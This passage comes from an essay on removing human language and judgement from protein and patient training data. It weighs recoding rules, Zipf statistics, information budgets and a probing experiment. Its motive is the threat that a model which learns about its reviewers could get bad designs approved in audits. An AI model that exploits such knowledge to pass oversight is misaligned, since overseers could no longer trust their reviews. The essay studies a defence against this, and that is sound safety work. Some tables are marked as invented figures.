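The psychologist S. S. Stevens used a similar idea in 1946 to classify scales of measurement by the changes that do them no harm:

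| Scale | Harmless changes | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | any one-to-one replacement | gene, strain, sex |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | pain score |
| Interval | changing the size of the unit and the zero point | temperature in °C, altitude |
| Ratio | changing the size of the unit | mass, volume |

The recoding rule in effect replaces everything on a nominal scale. It correctly replaces gene symbols and Latin names, which the translation rule doesn't. It also correctly keeps EC numbers. The number 3.2.1.21 shares its first three parts with the numbers of related enzymes, and a random code would hide that relationship.

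The rule's worst mistake is replacing the note "non-cyanogenic" with a code. The note is the most obvious piece of prose in the table, but it is also data, because it records a scientific finding that the code destroys. The rule fails on units for a similar reason. Codes for "microlitre" and "millilitre" would hide that a millilitre is a thousand microlitres, unless the program had converted the volumes first.

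The program has to replace each value as a whole. If it instead gave each word in the notes its own code, the result would be English in cipher, and a model could still learn which coded words go together and in what order.

The phrase "any scientific use" also needs a limit. Seringhaus and colleagues studied how biologists name genes, so for them the spelling of *tribbles* was data. If every possible use counts, nothing is just a label, so the developer has to decide first what the model is for.

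### Word frequencies and entropy

A statistical rule wouldn't need a schema, because it looks for patterns that language has and other data lack. The best-known pattern is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Zipf. *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) gives it as

N(n) ∝ n^(−ζ)

where N(n) is the number of different words that occur exactly n times in a text. The exponent ζ is often close to 2. If 900 words in a text occur once, about 225 should therefore occur twice and 100 three times. Researchers have confirmed the law for texts in hundreds of living and extinct languages, though the exponent varies.

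Bell and colleagues applied this to protein records in *An approach to describing and analysing bulk biological annotation quality* (2012). They counted the words in the comments that UniProt's curators write and fitted an exponent, α, to each release. The comments in Swiss-Prot broadly followed the law.

Bell and colleagues were interested in quality. Zipf had explained the law as a compromise between the speaker's effort and the listener's. On the scale they took from earlier work, an α of 2 means equal effort for both, and lower values mean less work for the writer. The examples for values below 1.6 are the language of young children and of people with advanced schizophrenia. Swiss-Prot's α fell over the years, so they concluded that its comments were becoming easier to write and harder to read.

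That conclusion depends on Zipf's explanation, which is still disputed. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) notes that many mechanisms can produce such a distribution and that researchers haven't agreed on one for language. Even random typing produces a similar one, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957. If a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar with equal probability, each extra letter multiplies the number of possible words by 26 and makes each one 27 times less likely. A word's frequency is then roughly inversely proportional to its rank raised to the power log 27 ÷ log 26, or about 1.01. In English, the exponent is about 1.

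A power law is weak evidence of language because some scientific data follow one too. *The language of gene ontology* reports that the terms assigned to genes follow Zipf's law, although annotators choose them from a closed list. *Protein Structure and Evolution* reports a power-law tail in the number of different amino acids that Swiss-Prot proteins contain. Its slope is about −23 for most of the range, so a program that checked the exponent would not mistake these data for language, but one that only looked for a straight line on a log-log plot would.

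The more basic problem is that word counts don't depend on spelling. If a program replaces every word with a unique code, the counts and the exponent stay the same, so a developer can't use the test to check whether recoding has worked.

Word counts are a good way to find boilerplate. Bell and colleagues saw a kink in the word-frequency curve for a 1998 release of Swiss-Prot, among words that occurred between 10,000 and 100,000 times. They plotted that release with and without its copyright text. The copyright notice probably explains the kink, because a notice repeated in every record would make each of its words occur about as many times as there are records.

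*Entropy*, the average information per symbol, does somewhat better on sequences. DNA has four letters, so each carries at most 2 bits, while English letters average a little over 4 when counted one at a time. Amino acids also average a little over 4 bits, so entropy separates proteins from English only when it takes context into account. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each English letter adds only about 1 bit for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters, whereas amino acids are almost as unpredictable when the preceding ones are known. But a value like "female" or AXL2 is far too short to measure this way.

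### Closeness to words in a language model

The embedding rule uses a language model to test whether a value resembles words. Pericharla and colleagues used this kind of test to compare gene symbols with opaque codes. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over the tokens in each name and identifier.

This rule addresses a developer's concern more directly than the others do, because it tests whether a value can lead back to the literature. It could also catch names that look like codes, such as MCF7, if the language model recognizes them.

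It is a poor test of individual values, though. A higher average score for matching pairs doesn't guarantee that any one symbol will score higher with its own protein's name than with another's. The results would also change with the language model. An opaque code that appears in enough papers may come to resemble its name, so a database that passed the test one year could fail it the next even if its values stayed the same.

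### Combining translation and recoding

The translation and recoding rules each get eight fields right and make different mistakes. Together they sort all ten fields and indicate what to do with each:

| | A random code loses nothing | A random code loses science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needs translation | recode: product, strain, sex | convert or drop: unit, note |
| Needs no translation | recode: gene, Latin name | keep: EC number, altitude, sequence |

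In the top right cell, a developer has to give up information. Units can be converted exactly into numbers, but notes can't, so dropping a note loses its content.

This is the best of these rules, but ten fields are an easy test, and the combination was chosen after the results were known. The rule does worse on some other fields. WIPO lists /frequency as language-dependent, so the rule would drop "23/108" along with "1 in 12" unless the program first checked for fractions.

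A more serious problem is that the rule can remove all the language and still leave in information about people. The rule keeps a pain score of 7 because the number needs no translation and a random code would lose the order of the scores. It replaces a psychiatrist's diagnosis with a code, but the pattern of codes still reflects the psychiatrist's judgement.

### Whether there is a line to find

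In *Data-Centric Biology* (2016), the philosopher Sabina Leonelli argues that an object is data only when people treat it as potential evidence for a claim and can pass it on to others. "Non-cyanogenic" is data for someone studying clover enzymes, as the spelling of *tribbles* is for someone studying biologists. On this view, neither the answer key nor a rule that looks only at a field can settle whether the field is data, because that depends on how people use it.

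Leonelli also stresses the work of curators, who label results so that scientists elsewhere can use them. Removing language, such as a column name, can therefore stop data from working as data, at least for human readers.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems, such as the international list of diseases, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They argue that categories contain the judgements and priorities of the people who drew them up, and that users stop noticing this once the categories are part of everyday forms and software. One of their cases is apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned people to racial groups that determined where they could live. Replacing the names of those groups with 0, 1, 2 and 3 would leave the officials' decisions in every record, along with their effects on people's addresses and health.

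In practice, a rule only has to serve its purpose. Applicants and patent offices can use WIPO's list to see which text may need a translator, though the list isn't a theory of language and some of its distinctions look arbitrary. A developer likewise needs a rule that keeps out knowledge of people without removing too much of the science, even if a linguist would separate data from language differently.

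This reply works well against Leonelli's objection. If whether something is data depends on its use, the developer can specify the use, such as predicting protein structures with a model that never reads prose. It is then possible to say whether most fields are data. Applying the recoding rule means checking whether a value serves as evidence at all, which is close to using Leonelli's definition as a test.

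Bowker and Star's argument is harder to answer this way. The developer wants to keep human judgement out of the data, but Bowker and Star show that it is in the categories as well as the words. A rule about language cannot remove it from the categories. The developer needs some way to measure how much a field reveals about people, whatever form the field takes.

### A cutoff or a budget

A sharp cutoff either keeps or removes each field. Two people who apply the rule should get the same result, and an auditor can check a dataset without knowing any biology. The drawback is that the rule treats a field with a trace of human judgement the same as a page of prose.

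With a graded budget, the developer sets a limit on the total human information and decides where to spend it. Capacity in bits gives a rough upper bound. For an invented dataset of a million patient records, the limits would be:

| What the developer keeps | Most it can hold |
| --- | --- |
| a note of up to 1,000 characters in each record | 821 megabytes |
| sex, with ten options | 415 kilobytes |
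| a yes-or-no diagnosis | 125 kilobytes |
| the spellings of 19,000 gene symbols, listed once | 61 kilobytes |

Everything except the notes would fit within a one-megabyte budget. A strict cutoff would also remove the diagnoses, which a psychiatric genetics model needs.

But capacity is a crude measure. Altitude readings have plenty of capacity and reveal almost nothing about people, and most of what the sex column holds is also in the gene measurements. A better budget would count only the mutual information between the fields and human judgement, H. For two fields A and B, this is

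I(A, B; H) = I(A; H) + I(B; H | A)

The last term is what B reveals to someone who already knows A, and it can be much larger than what B reveals alone. A laboratory code and a date may each reveal little about who made a decision, but together they may identify one person. Relinking works similarly, since one readable field can help identify the codes in others. A developer who checks fields one at a time and adds up the results could therefore far exceed the budget without noticing.

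The choice also depends on which safety argument the developer accepts. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits allows a budget, while Garrabrant's later argument about oversight favours a cutoff.

Even for audits, the budget should probably be small. In the earlier example, good designs passed 95% of the time and bad ones 5%, so a pass multiplied the odds that a design was good by 19. If the system's information about its reviewers raises the pass rate for bad designs to 10%, the multiplier falls by half, to 9.5. Raising that rate by another ten points, to 20%, only halves the multiplier again, to about 4.8.

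### Probing a trained model

An experiment could help to settle whether a cutoff or a budget makes more sense. The developer would train several models of the same size from scratch on different versions of the same protein records:

- sequences and measurements only;
- records stripped by the combined rule, with codes in place of names;
- the same stripped records with 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the notes put back;
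- complete records.

The test should measure knowledge of human judgement and as little else as possible. Suppose reviewers assessed many proposed proteins and a laboratory then made them. The developer takes 1,000 designs that failed in the laboratory, half of which the reviewers had approved. Each model is given only the sequences and has to predict which designs the reviewers approved. This measures something close to the ability that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

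Each model makes its predictions one at a time and learns the correct answer after each. Its total cost in bits is

L = −Σ log₂ p(correct verdict on design i, given the designs and verdicts before it)

A model that always guessed 50% would need 1,000 bits. A model that started out knowing something about reviewers would need fewer than one that had to learn it all during the test. The results might look like these invented ones:

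| Earlier training | Bits needed | Saved compared with measurements only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 940 | – |
| sequences and measurements only | 850 | 0 |
| stripped and recoded records | 848 | 2 |
| complete records | 790 | 60 |

The developer has to compare against the model trained on measurements. Knowing about proteins makes it easier to learn anything about them, including what reviewers like in them, and here that accounts for the first 90 bits. The developer should also train each model several times, since a saving of 2 bits could easily be luck.

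The models trained with some notes put back would show how the saving grows with the share of notes. If the saving rises smoothly, there is no natural place for a cutoff, and a budget makes sense. If it stays near zero and then jumps, the developer can set a cutoff safely below the jump. If even 0.1% of the notes produces a clear saving, only a strict rule will work.

For the oversight argument, the developer also needs to know whether an observer could find knowledge of people inside the model. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from the model's internal vectors while the model stays fixed. Here, the fact could be which genes researchers have studied most. A probe can learn a pattern that the model hadn't learned, so in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang recommend comparing its accuracy with that of a probe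 trained on random labels. A second comparison, with a probe that sees only the raw measurements, would identify facts that were already in the data.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may store the information in a form that a simple classifier can't read. Probing the complete-records model provides a partial check. If the probe finds nothing there either, the test isn't sensitive enough to show that the other models lack the information.

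No one has publicly reported running this experiment. An easy first step would be to probe Evo 2, an existing model trained almost entirely on DNA. My guess is that a model would learn nothing measurable about reviewers from stripped records, and that any effect of the leftover names would appear only after the model is trained on prose.

The same setup can test whether the names link the data to human knowledge. The developer would train two of the models, one with gene symbols and one with random codes, on the same small set of scientific abstracts, and then repeat the test with the 1,000 designs. If the names do provide that link, the model with gene symbols should improve more.
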